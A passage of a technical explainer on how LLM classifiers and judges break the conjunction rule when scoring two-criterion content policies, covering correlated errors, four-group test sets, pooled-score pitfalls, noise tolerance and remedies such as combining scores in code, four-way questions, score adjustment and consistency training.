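Doctors use the same rule when they diagnose a disease only if two tests are both positive. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls it "believe the negative", because one negative result rules out the diagnosis. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers often assume independent errors because this simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers rarely report how tests depend on each other. The assumption can fail badly. For example, a Covid antibody test may turn positive only weeks after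 infection, when a PCR test, which detects the virus itself, is already negative again.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, gives the correction for correlated errors. The share of healthy animals that test positive twice is the product of the two false-positive rates plus the covariance, a measure of how often the errors occur together. If both rates are 10 per cent, the covariance can be at most 0.09. At that maximum, the combined false-positive rate is 10 per cent instead of the 1 per cent expected from independent errors, so the second test prevents no false positives.

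The medical formulas apply to two tests for one disease, so they cover only texts that meet both criteria or neither. With two different criteria, some texts may meet only one. The table shows the percentage of each group that the system admits, first when errors on the two questions are independent and then when they occur on exactly the same texts.

| Text meets | Independent errors | Fully shared errors | Possible range |
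|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 81% | 90% | 80–90% |
| Only weapons | 9% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Only fiction | 9% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Neither | 1% | 10% | 0–10% |

Shared errors help with texts that meet only one criterion. If both answers about a non-fiction weapons text are wrong, the system labels it "not weapons, but fiction" and still rejects it. But errors can depend on each other in other ways. A classifier biased towards yes on certain texts, whatever the question, could mislabel 10 per cent of the weapons reports as fiction, correctly label all of those as weapons texts, and so admit the full 10 per cent.

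Using a different model for each criterion doesn't make errors independent, as the comparison of LLM judges showed, so the operator has to measure the error rate for each group directly.

### A test set with four groups

A test set for two criteria should contain texts that meet both, only the first, only the second, and neither. The groups should otherwise be similar. If every weapons story is long and violent and every text in the "neither" group is a short recipe, a classifier could score well without checking either criterion.

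Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, solved a similar problem in a test of whether models know when to act. They paired each of two tools with each of two situations. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, and an industrial dehumidifier does the opposite. All four questions require the same facts about the tools, but the model also has to read the situation to answer correctly. A simple classifier trained on the questions' wording did no better than chance on new situations with unfamiliar tools.

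For weapons and fiction, a set of four might look like this:

| Text | Weapons | Fiction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short story in which a hunter cleans a rifle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A magazine report in which a hunter cleans a rifle | Yes | No | No |
| A short story in which a baker cleans an oven | No | Yes | No |
| A magazine report in which a baker cleans an oven | No | No | No |

The first two texts are a minimal pair, meaning that the only relevant difference between them is the framing. If the classifier gives both the same joint score, it is ignoring the framing. Some texts should also contain words that suggest the wrong label, such as a news report that calls itself a "story" or a manual for a glue gun. Otherwise, a classifier could pass by looking for "rifle" and "story".

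The "neither" group should include difficult texts as well as easy ones. A bread recipe scores close to zero on every question, so it is almost useless for testing double overextension. A fencing memoir with partly invented dialogue is more useful, provided annotators decide it meets neither criterion. The operator should report separate error rates for easy and difficult texts, since adding recipes would be enough to lower a combined rate.

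Annotators should label weapons, fiction and the conjunction separately, because combining majority votes on the two criteria can put a text in the "both" group when most annotators think it doesn't belong there. Suppose one annotator says a text meets both criteria, another says only weapons and a third says only fiction. Each criterion gets two votes out of three, so the combined label would be "both", even though only one annotator chose it.

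People's labels for the conjunction may also be wrong, since Hampton's participants overextended too. If different people answer the three questions (A, B, and "A and B"), no answer can influence another, but the operator can't check whether any one person was consistent. A compromise is for each annotator to answer all three, each on a different day. If an annotator's conjunction label contradicts their other two, they may have made a mistake, or the compound question may mean something other than "A and B". The operator should find out which before counting the classifier's answer as an error.

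Confirming a low error rate takes many texts. If a classifier admits none of 100 "neither" texts, its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 texts with no errors. Distinguishing a rate of 1 per cent from one of 10 per cent, the two extremes in the example, takes far fewer texts.

### What a pooled score hides

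Many studies report one F1 score for all groups combined, which can hide an increase in one type of error. Suppose a test set has 100 texts in each of the four groups. With independent errors, the system from the example admits 81 texts that meet both criteria and 19 that don't, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.81. With fully shared errors, it admits 90 that meet both and 10 that don't, so F1 rises to 0.90 and accuracy rises from 90.5 to 95 per cent. However, the number of texts wrongly admitted from the "neither" group also rises, from 1 to 10.

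In use, messages that meet neither criterion may be by far the largest group. Suppose that out of 10,000 messages, 100 meet both criteria, 400 concern only weapons, 1,500 are only fiction and 8,000 are neither. The system with independent errors wrongly admits 251 messages, and its F1 is 0.38. The system with shared errors did better on the balanced test set, but here it wrongly admits 800 messages, all from the "neither" group, and its F1 is only 0.18.

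Munot reports that, on a task where each request needed two tools, Jev achieved an F1 of 0.87 pooled across all individual choices but selected exactly the right pair in only 57 per cent of requests. A pooled score can likewise overstate the performance of a two-criterion classifier, which may judge most individual criteria correctly and still get many conjunctions wrong.

It also helps to separate how well a classifier distinguishes two groups from how readily it says yes. Dong and colleagues describe two models that decided about equally well whether to use a tool, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

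Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology, has a measure for each of these properties. Let H be the share of "both" texts that the classifier admits, F the share of "neither" texts that it admits, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

strictness = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity here means the ability to tell the groups apart, which differs from its medical meaning. Strictness is the "criterion" in the study's title. With independent errors, the example system has a sensitivity of 3.2 and a strictness of 0.7. With shared errors, these drop to 2.6 and 0. Shared errors therefore make the system worse at telling "both" from "neither", although its F1 on the balanced test set rises. An operator can correct excessive strictness by moving a threshold, but raising sensitivity requires better scores.

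### How noise imitates a conjunction failure

Scores that vary at random can make a consistent classifier look incoherent. Suppose the true scores for weapons, fiction and the conjunction are all 0.5. These are coherent, because the joint score may equal the lower component score. Now suppose each reading is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, independently of the others. There are eight equally likely outcomes:

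| Weapons | Fiction | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Double overextension |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Single overextension |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Single overextension |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No failure |
| Any of the four pairs | | 0.4 | No failure |

Three of the eight outcomes break the upper bound, and one of those three is a double overextension. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts the text as meeting both criteria but rejects it on each criterion separately in one test out of eight.

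The way an auditor selects texts can make this much worse. Suppose the auditor is looking for texts that the classifier rejects on each criterion separately but accepts as meeting both, and so keeps only texts it rejected on both criteria separately. In the example, both component readings for these texts were low by chance. The joint reading is still 0.6 half the time, so the auditor finds a double overextension in 50 per cent of the selected texts. Asking all three questions again and using only the new answers brings the rate back to 12.5 per cent.

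An auditor who averages repeated readings also has to ignore differences below some tolerance to get rid of violations caused by noise. If the three true scores are equal and the noise can take any value, each of the three averages is equally likely to be the highest. Averaging makes the violations smaller, but the joint score will still be the highest in a third of tests and above at least one component score in two thirds, however small the noise becomes.

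### Repeats, noise floor and tolerance

The tolerance needed depends on how much a model's answers vary, and Jev's vary slightly. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 1,000 requests exactly and got the same choice in 98.0 per cent of cases, but identical probabilities in only 40.7 per cent. An option's probability changed by 0.012 on average, the same as Li and colleagues found. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a newer version of Jev made the same choice in all 50 repeated pairs, and probabilities changed by 0.014 on average and 0.070 at most.

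An auditor can use two runs to estimate how often noise alone would break the conjunction rule. Li and colleagues did this for statements and their negations, and a similar calculation works here. Let x₁ and x₂ be the joint scores from the two runs and a₁ and a₂ the scores for one criterion. For each text, the auditor calculates

((x₁ − x₂) − (a₁ − a₂)) / √2

This difference shows how far noise can separate the joint score from the component score when the true scores are equal. The auditor measures how often its absolute value exceeds the tolerance, then halves that rate because only a joint score that is too high breaks the upper bound. Adding the halved rates for the two criteria gives a conservative estimate of the false failure rate.

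An auditor should repeat any test that exceeds Feng's tolerance of 0.05, because noise between runs could have caused the failure. Jev's average change between runs was 0.012. If that noise followed a bell curve, it would cause a false failure in fewer than one test in a thousand. But a change of 0.070 appeared in only 50 pairs, which suggests that large changes are more common than a bell curve predicts.

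The choice of tolerance can decide which model looks better. Li and colleagues compared Jev with the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B wrote down. With a tolerance of 0.1, Qwen was more consistent, because its scores for a statement and its negation were off by more than that in 11.9 per cent of pairs, against 19.0 per cent for Jev. But Qwen gave the same verdict to a statement and its negation in 57 of 480 pairs, against 32 for Jev. An auditor should fix the tolerance before seeing the results, and also report the contradictory verdicts and the size of the violations.

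Models that give extreme scores can also seem more consistent, because probabilities near 0 or 1 leave less room for contradictions. Li and colleagues dealt with this by comparing Jev and Qwen on pairs where both had given the original statement similar probabilities. A comparison of overextension in two classifiers could likewise use texts to which both give similar component scores.

### Wording, order and context

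Repeating the same request can't detect a bias that is the same every time. If a compound question consistently scores 0.1 higher because of how it is phrased, every repeat will show the same failure. The auditor therefore needs several wordings of each component question and of the compound question. If a failure appears with one wording but not with four others, that wording is a more likely cause than the model's ability to combine criteria.

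In Munot's tennis example, changing the question turned Jev's rejections of two passages into acceptances at a threshold of 0.5. When asked whether each passage supports the answer, Jev gave yes probabilities of 0.31 and 0.14. When asked whether each contains information that answers part of the question, it gave 0.63 and 0.52. As Munot points out, the questions differ in meaning as well as wording. Before comparing scores, the auditor should check that people give the same answers to every version of a question.

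The test should include some questions worded so that the correct answer is reversed, to reveal any general bias toward "yes" or "no". Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. Of the 16 models tested, four seemed reluctant to use tools mainly because of a bias toward answering "no". A reversed compound question, such as "Does this text fail at least one of the two criteria?", could reveal a similar bias. But it introduces a negation, which models often handle badly, so the auditor should analyse results from reversed questions separately.

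Choice questions should also be tested with the options in different orders. In one test by Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev had to choose between eliminating one risk and preventing more harm overall. It chose to prevent more harm 99.6 per cent of the time when that option came second, but 65.6 per cent when it came first.

Irrelevant details can also change a score. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to sentence a shoplifter after telling it the total of two dice. As the total went from 2 to 12, the average sentence rose from 6.34 to 6.81 months. The effect is small, but it is a reason to keep names, numbers and background details the same in a minimal pair, and to use identical text for all three questions.

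To judge whether a change in order or context has a real effect, an auditor has to compare it with how much the answers vary when nothing changes. *Prism-1* (2026) measured this by putting 31 identical copies of each question in one request. The answers differed in 1.3 per cent of cases for Jev and 0.7 per cent for Mercury Decide, another decision model. When the options themselves changed, the flip rates were 4.7 per cent for Jev and 7.6 per cent for Mercury Decide, well above this noise.

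Hosted models may also change while a test is running. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* checked for this by repeating some questions at the end and found no more variation than in ordinary repeats. An auditor who asks all the component questions one week and all the compound questions the next could mistake a model update for a conjunction failure, so mixing the two kinds of question is safer.

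### A baseline that never sees the text

The final control is to remove the text and ask the same questions. Deußer and colleagues did this with multiple-choice exam questions that mostly required calculation, showing Jev only the subject and the four options. Its accuracy dropped from 94.3 to 31.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the options alone revealed little about the answers. The test couldn't rule out that Jev had memorised complete questions with their answers.

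A model that ignores the text can still score well on some measures of two-criterion classification. On a test set with four equal groups, one for each combination of the two criteria, always answering no to the compound question is right 75 per cent of the time, and always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.40. A model that returns 0.50 for weapons, 0.50 for fiction and 0.25 for both on every text never breaks the conjunction rule, like JevBench's dummy model, and is perfectly calibrated on this test set. Comparing average joint scores across the four groups reveals the problem, because this model's average is the same in all of them.

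## What prevents or repairs conjunction failure?

An operator can combine the criteria in code, ask about all four combinations in one question, correct inconsistent scores afterwards, or train the model to give consistent answers. The costs in this table are relative to asking one compound question about two criteria.

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it guarantees | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine separate scores in code | One more question per item | No overextension | Wrong component scores stay wrong |
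| Ask one four-way question | None | Four consistent probabilities | They may contradict separate answers |
| Adjust the scores | Two more questions per item | Three consistent scores | Adds no information about the text |
| Train for consistency | A training run | Nothing | Some failures remain |

### Combining the scores in code

Combining separate scores with a t-norm rules out overextension, and the minimum rule rejects the made-up item. This method works with any model and needs no labelled examples. It also adds fairly little overhead, since a decision model takes both questions in one request.

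Asking separate questions doesn't help much unless code also combines the answers. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) gave decision models multiple-choice questions about images, sometimes merging two options into one, "A or B". The merged option should get the sum of the probabilities of A and B. For the smallest model, d3-lite, making the answers to the merged and original questions match would have meant moving an average of 14.8 percentage points of probability between options. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option reduced this only to 11.6 points. The model still had to judge "A or B" as a whole. Adding the two original probabilities in code would have removed the mismatch.

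Code can do this only if it has a list of the parts. Noh and colleagues point out that software may not have one when a user or another program writes the options. A moderation service that accepts policies as free text has the same problem, because somebody must first split each policy into criteria.

A criterion can also depend on the rest of the policy. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges about one rule at a time, but always included the general rules about how to apply the others and any rule that the one in question explicitly mentioned. An operator who splits a policy should do the same, or a criterion may lose an exception that appears elsewhere in the text.

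For exemption policies, the operator should also compute the "not" in code, by subtracting the fiction score from 1. Feng tested negations built from templates, such as "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?" The scores for the original question and its negation added up to 1, to within 0.05, in only 7 per cent of tests. With naturally worded opposites, they did so in 42 per cent. Subtraction ensures that the two scores always add up to 1.

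None of this corrects the component scores. If they are too low, the code can reject a text that the classifier would have judged correctly with the compound question. The method also fails for phrases that don't mean "A and B", so a policy on fake guns needs "fake gun" as a single criterion.

### One question with four answers

The operator can instead ask which of four descriptions fits the text: weapons fiction, weapons but not fiction, fiction but not weapons, or neither. The answers form a consistent probability table, so a conjunction failure is impossible. Unlike a t-norm, the model can also account for how the criteria are related.

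The options must not overlap. In Imperatrice and colleagues' choice test, anyone who fitted the longer option also fitted the shorter one, so the two probabilities didn't form a table of this kind.

Merging the three remaining options into "not both" is also risky. In the image study, a merged option got 11.5 points less on average than the sum of its parts. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in the text model Jev, whose probability for "either of these two labels" was 0.137 lower on average than the sum of its probabilities for the two labels. If a merged "not both" option loses probability in this way, "both" gains it.

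The verdict should come from a threshold on the probability of "both", because the most probable option can contradict each criterion's total probability. Suppose the model gives 0.35 to "both" (weapons fiction), 0.30 to weapons only, 0.05 to fiction only and 0.30 to neither. "Both" is the most probable option, although the total for fiction is only 0.40. When "both" is the most probable option, at least one of the two totals must be 0.5 or more, because they add up to 1 plus the probability of "both" minus the probability of "neither", which is at least 1.

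The totals may also disagree with the model's answers to separate questions about each criterion, as they usually did in JevBench. A similar three-label comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that this is hard to correct. Jev's yes/no and multiple-choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091 on average. Rescaling the yes/no probabilities to add up to 1 did not reduce the difference, which was then 0.096, so the formats differ in more than scale. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different question forms in one decision rule. An operator who adopts the four-way question should therefore take the component scores from it too, and set new thresholds for them.

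### Asking for all the estimates together

A looser version of this remedy is to ask for several probabilities in one request and rely on the model to keep them consistent. Jhang (2026) tested it in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using 20 character sketches and 15 pairs of events. Each sketch came with a statement A that fitted the person and a less likely statement B. In one sketch, Tomasz hikes nearly every weekend with a camera and a field guide and lists every bird species he has seen. Statement A is that he belongs to a birdwatching club, and statement B is that he drives a long-haul truck. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the conjunction a probability of 2 per cent.

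The models estimated the probabilities of A, B, "B and A" and "B or A", either in four separate calls or in one call. Jhang subtracted the probability of B from that of "B and A", which should never give a positive number. For the character sketches, the average difference was higher with separate calls in all four preregistered comparisons:

| Model | Separate calls minus one call |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.46 points |
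| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.30 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 3.37 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 3.34 points |

All four effects are below 5 points, the smallest effect Jhang had decided in advance to treat as important. They also don't establish that one call produces fewer conjunction failures. A conjunction score that drops from 10 points below B to 13 below adds as much to the average effect as one that drops from 2 points above B to 1 below, but only the second stops breaking the rule. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the conjunction was already below B on average in separate calls, so part of the effect may come from valid scores dropping further.

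The cause is uncertain too. In a single call, the model can apply the rule that the conjunction should be no more probable than B, but a single call also avoids the random variation that separate calls add between answers. Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates of each probability instead of one, and found no confirmed effect on the conjunction.

Unlike the four-way question, a joint request doesn't guarantee consistent answers, because the model can return four numbers that contradict one another. It also puts the criteria in the same context, where the judgment on one can influence the judgment on the other (a halo effect). The four-way question is the better choice for an operator who wants to send one request per item.

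### Adjusting the scores afterwards

If the operator already has all three scores, code can replace them with the nearest consistent ones. These are usually found by least squares, as the scores within the Fréchet bounds that minimise the sum of the squared changes.

For the made-up item, the component scores are 0.45 and 0.40 and the joint score is 0.55. The joint score has to come down to the fiction score or below, and the smallest change that achieves this moves both to their average, 0.475. But that is still above the weapons score of 0.45, so the weapons score has to move as well. All three scores must therefore end up equal, and the value with the smallest sum of squared distances from three numbers is their mean:

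(0.45 + 0.40 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.467

The weapons score rises by 0.017 and the fiction score by 0.067, but the joint score falls by 0.083. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier no longer admits the item.

When the joint score exceeds only one component score, the calculation stops after the first step. Component scores of 0.80 and 0.40 with a joint score of 0.55 become 0.80 and 0.475 with a joint score of 0.475. A joint score that is too low needs a different correction. If the component scores are 0.90 and 0.80, a joint score of 0.45 is 0.25 below the lower bound of 0.70. Least squares splits this shortfall equally among the three scores, lowering each component score by 0.083 and raising the joint score by the same amount. The component scores become 0.817 and 0.717, and the joint score becomes 0.533, which just meets the new lower bound.

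There is a mathematical argument for doing this. As Li and colleagues note, incoherent forecasts are dominated under proper scoring rules, which means some coherent set of forecasts gets a better score whatever the truth is. The table shows this for the made-up item using the squared penalty, which adds up the squared differences between the three scores and the correct answers (0 or 1) for each possible truth.

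| If the text is | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons fiction | 0.865 | 0.853 |
| Weapons, not fiction | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| Fiction, not weapons | 0.865 | 0.720 |
| Neither | 0.665 | 0.653 |

The repair lowers the total penalty in every row, but it can make an individual score worse. If the text is weapons fiction, the repair moves the joint score further from the truth, from 0.55 to 0.467, and raises that score's penalty from 0.20 to 0.28. Since the operator acts on the joint score, the repair turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

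The repair can't detect when this happens because its only input is the three scores. A gunsmith thriller and a cake recipe with the same scores get the same correction. The repair makes the scores coherent by spreading the disagreement across all three, without new evidence about which one was wrong.

It doesn't always reject an item that failed both separate checks, either. Scores of 0.48, 0.49 and 0.56 all become 0.51, so the classifier accepts the item on every question, including the two it had answered no. The minimum rule would have rejected the item at 0.48.

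Least squares also treats the three answers as equally reliable unless the operator gives them different weights. If the compound question counts four times as much as each component question, the made-up item's scores become (0.45 + 0.40 + 4 × 0.55) / 6, or 0.508, and the classifier admits it again. Choosing the weights well requires labelled texts, and an operator with enough of them could fit the joint score to the labels directly.

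### Why "breaks any rule" is the same problem

The available studies of consistency training concern "or" more than "and", but De Morgan's law in logic connects the two. A response obeys the first rule and all the others if and only if it doesn't break the first or any other, so the probability that it obeys every rule is 1 minus the probability that it breaks at least one.

Suppose a judge gives 0.70 to "breaks rule 1" and 0.40 to "breaks any rule". The second number should be at least 0.70, because breaking rule 1 is one way to break a rule. Subtracting both from 1 gives 0.30 for "obeys rule 1" and 0.60 for "obeys every rule", so the conjunction scores higher than one of its parts. A judge that is too lenient about a whole set of rules is therefore overextending the conjunction "obeys every rule".

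Liao and colleagues found this leniency in six LLM judges, using 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each judge said whether a conversation broke a rule, answering yes (scored 1), unsure (½) or no (0). The verdict on the whole set of rules should equal the highest of the verdicts on the separate rules. This is the minimum rule for "obeys every rule", restated for "breaks at least one rule".

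In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation of the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but flagged no violation when given all the rules.

The judges contradicted their separate verdicts in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Some of that increase would occur without any leniency. If each separate verdict had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a mistaken yes, 68 per cent of conversations would have at least one mistaken yes among their 57 verdicts. But random mistakes don't explain why almost all the significant changes for individual rules were in the lenient direction.

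The judges had little trouble combining verdicts. When they had to list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list. But they judged individual rules more leniently when the same request contained other rules. Combining the verdicts from one shared request in code would therefore leave most of this leniency in place.

### Training a judge to match its separate verdicts

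Liao and colleagues trained one of the judges, Gemma-4-31B, to give an overall verdict that agrees with its separate ones. They first asked the untrained model about each rule separately, twice per rule, and calculated the probability of each overall verdict, taking the overall verdict to be the highest separate one. During training, the judge saw all the rules together and received a reward equal to the calculated probability of the overall verdict it gave. It also received smaller format rewards for listing every rule and for agreeing with its own list. A penalty for drifting from the untrained model discouraged it from becoming consistent by changing its verdicts on single rules.

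On conversations outside the training set, the share of inconsistent verdicts fell from 70.9 to 37.5 per cent. Training changed 36.4 per cent of the judge's overall verdicts but only 3.7 per cent of its verdicts on single rules, so most of the improvement came from the overall verdicts, as intended. The judge's average reasoning also grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens.

The effect on accuracy is unknown, because the conversations have no agreed correct verdicts. The judge is trained to copy the separate verdicts, including any mistakes in them. Some of the biggest differences were on rules such as "be warm" and "be creative", and a judge that sees one of these alone may well be too strict. Liao and colleagues say that training the separate verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid. If the separate verdicts are the better ones, a perfectly trained judge would only match what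 an operator can already get by combining them in code, though with one request instead of 57. That advantage matters much less with two criteria.

Changing the prompt took fewer resources but was unreliable. Requiring a verdict on every rule made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Rewriting the rules worked better. An automated system looked for conversations on which the rules were ambiguous and revised the wording. Under the two best revisions, 17.8 and 21.4 per cent of conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while about 4 per cent went from consistent to inconsistent. Both revisions set priorities among the rules and added exemptions. These changes affect the policy as well as the judge's consistency, so a person has to check that the new rules still match what the operator wants.

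### Training vision models on regrouped options

The failure in the image study is the same problem in another form. When d3-lite was shown a picture and asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, it gave 0.98 to the correct answer, "upper left". When Noh and colleagues merged that option with "bottom right", the merged option got 0.31, and the model chose "center". By De Morgan's law, rating "A or B" below A implies rating "not A and not B" above "not A".

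In 31 per cent of 3,427 cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most probable part. Of four formulas for predicting the merged option's strength from its parts, the sum did worst and the geometric mean did best on d3-lite. This is close to Hampton's finding about how people judge conjunctions, although here the model seems to average the parts when it should add them.

Their training method, CORE, presents each question in several versions, with the options reordered, merged or split into groups, or with one option removed or added. All versions share one set of target probabilities, a mixture of 70 per cent the model's answer before this training and 30 per cent the correct label. If the target is 0.71 for A and 0.215 for B, the target for "A or B" is 0.925. The model samples answers, and the reward is positive if the model gave the sampled answer a probability below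 its target and negative if the probability was above it.

These are the results for d3-lite. Mismatch is the number of points that would have to move between options, and accuracy is measured on the original and regrouped questions together. LLM-as-Jev is an existing method that trains on labels while keeping the model close to its original answers.

| Training | Mismatch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
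| None | 14.8 | 60.8% |
| Labels, original questions | 19.3 | 66.6% |
| LLM-as-Jev, original questions | 14.4 | 66.8% |
| LLM-as-Jev, regrouped questions | 9.4 | about 68.9% |
| CORE without labels | 5.5 | 64.3% |
| CORE | 5.8 | 67.1% |

Ordinary training on labels made the model more accurate but less coherent. CORE improved both, though LLM-as-Jev was more accurate than CORE when it used the same regrouped questions. The most informative result is from CORE without labels, which shows that training a model only to give mutually consistent answers can raise its accuracy. Part of that gain probably comes from the regrouped questions, on which the untrained model makes avoidable mistakes.

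The model's average top probability on the original questions was 63.7 per cent before training and 63.8 per cent afterwards, so the improvement didn't come from moving its answers towards equal probabilities. CORE also reduced the mismatch in all five model sizes, to between 4.1 and 5.8 points, and raised accuracy by 3.2 to 6.3 points. The largest model's average calibration error rose slightly, from 1.7 to 3.2 points. Training d3-lite took 42 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the trained model takes no more compute to run.

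Verdicts improved less than the probabilities did. At a threshold of 0.5, the untrained model's verdict on a merged option contradicted its original probabilities in 18.6 per cent of cases. CORE reduced this to 7.4 per cent, and the rate for LLM-as-Jev with regrouped questions was 8.4 per cent.

The gains also depend on the training material. Training d3-lite on a different set of images reduced the mismatch only to 8.3 points and raised accuracy only to 62.2 per cent. When the researchers wrote merged options as "X / Y" instead of "X or Y", the mismatch was 11.7 points.

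An operator could try the same method on a text classifier by merging options in the four-way question. For example, "weapons fiction" and "weapons but not fiction" merge into "concerns weapons". But Noh and colleagues tested only merged options that list their parts, and they left broader descriptions such as "left half" to future work. "Concerns weapons" is one of these broader descriptions, so their results don't show whether the training would make its score agree with the table.
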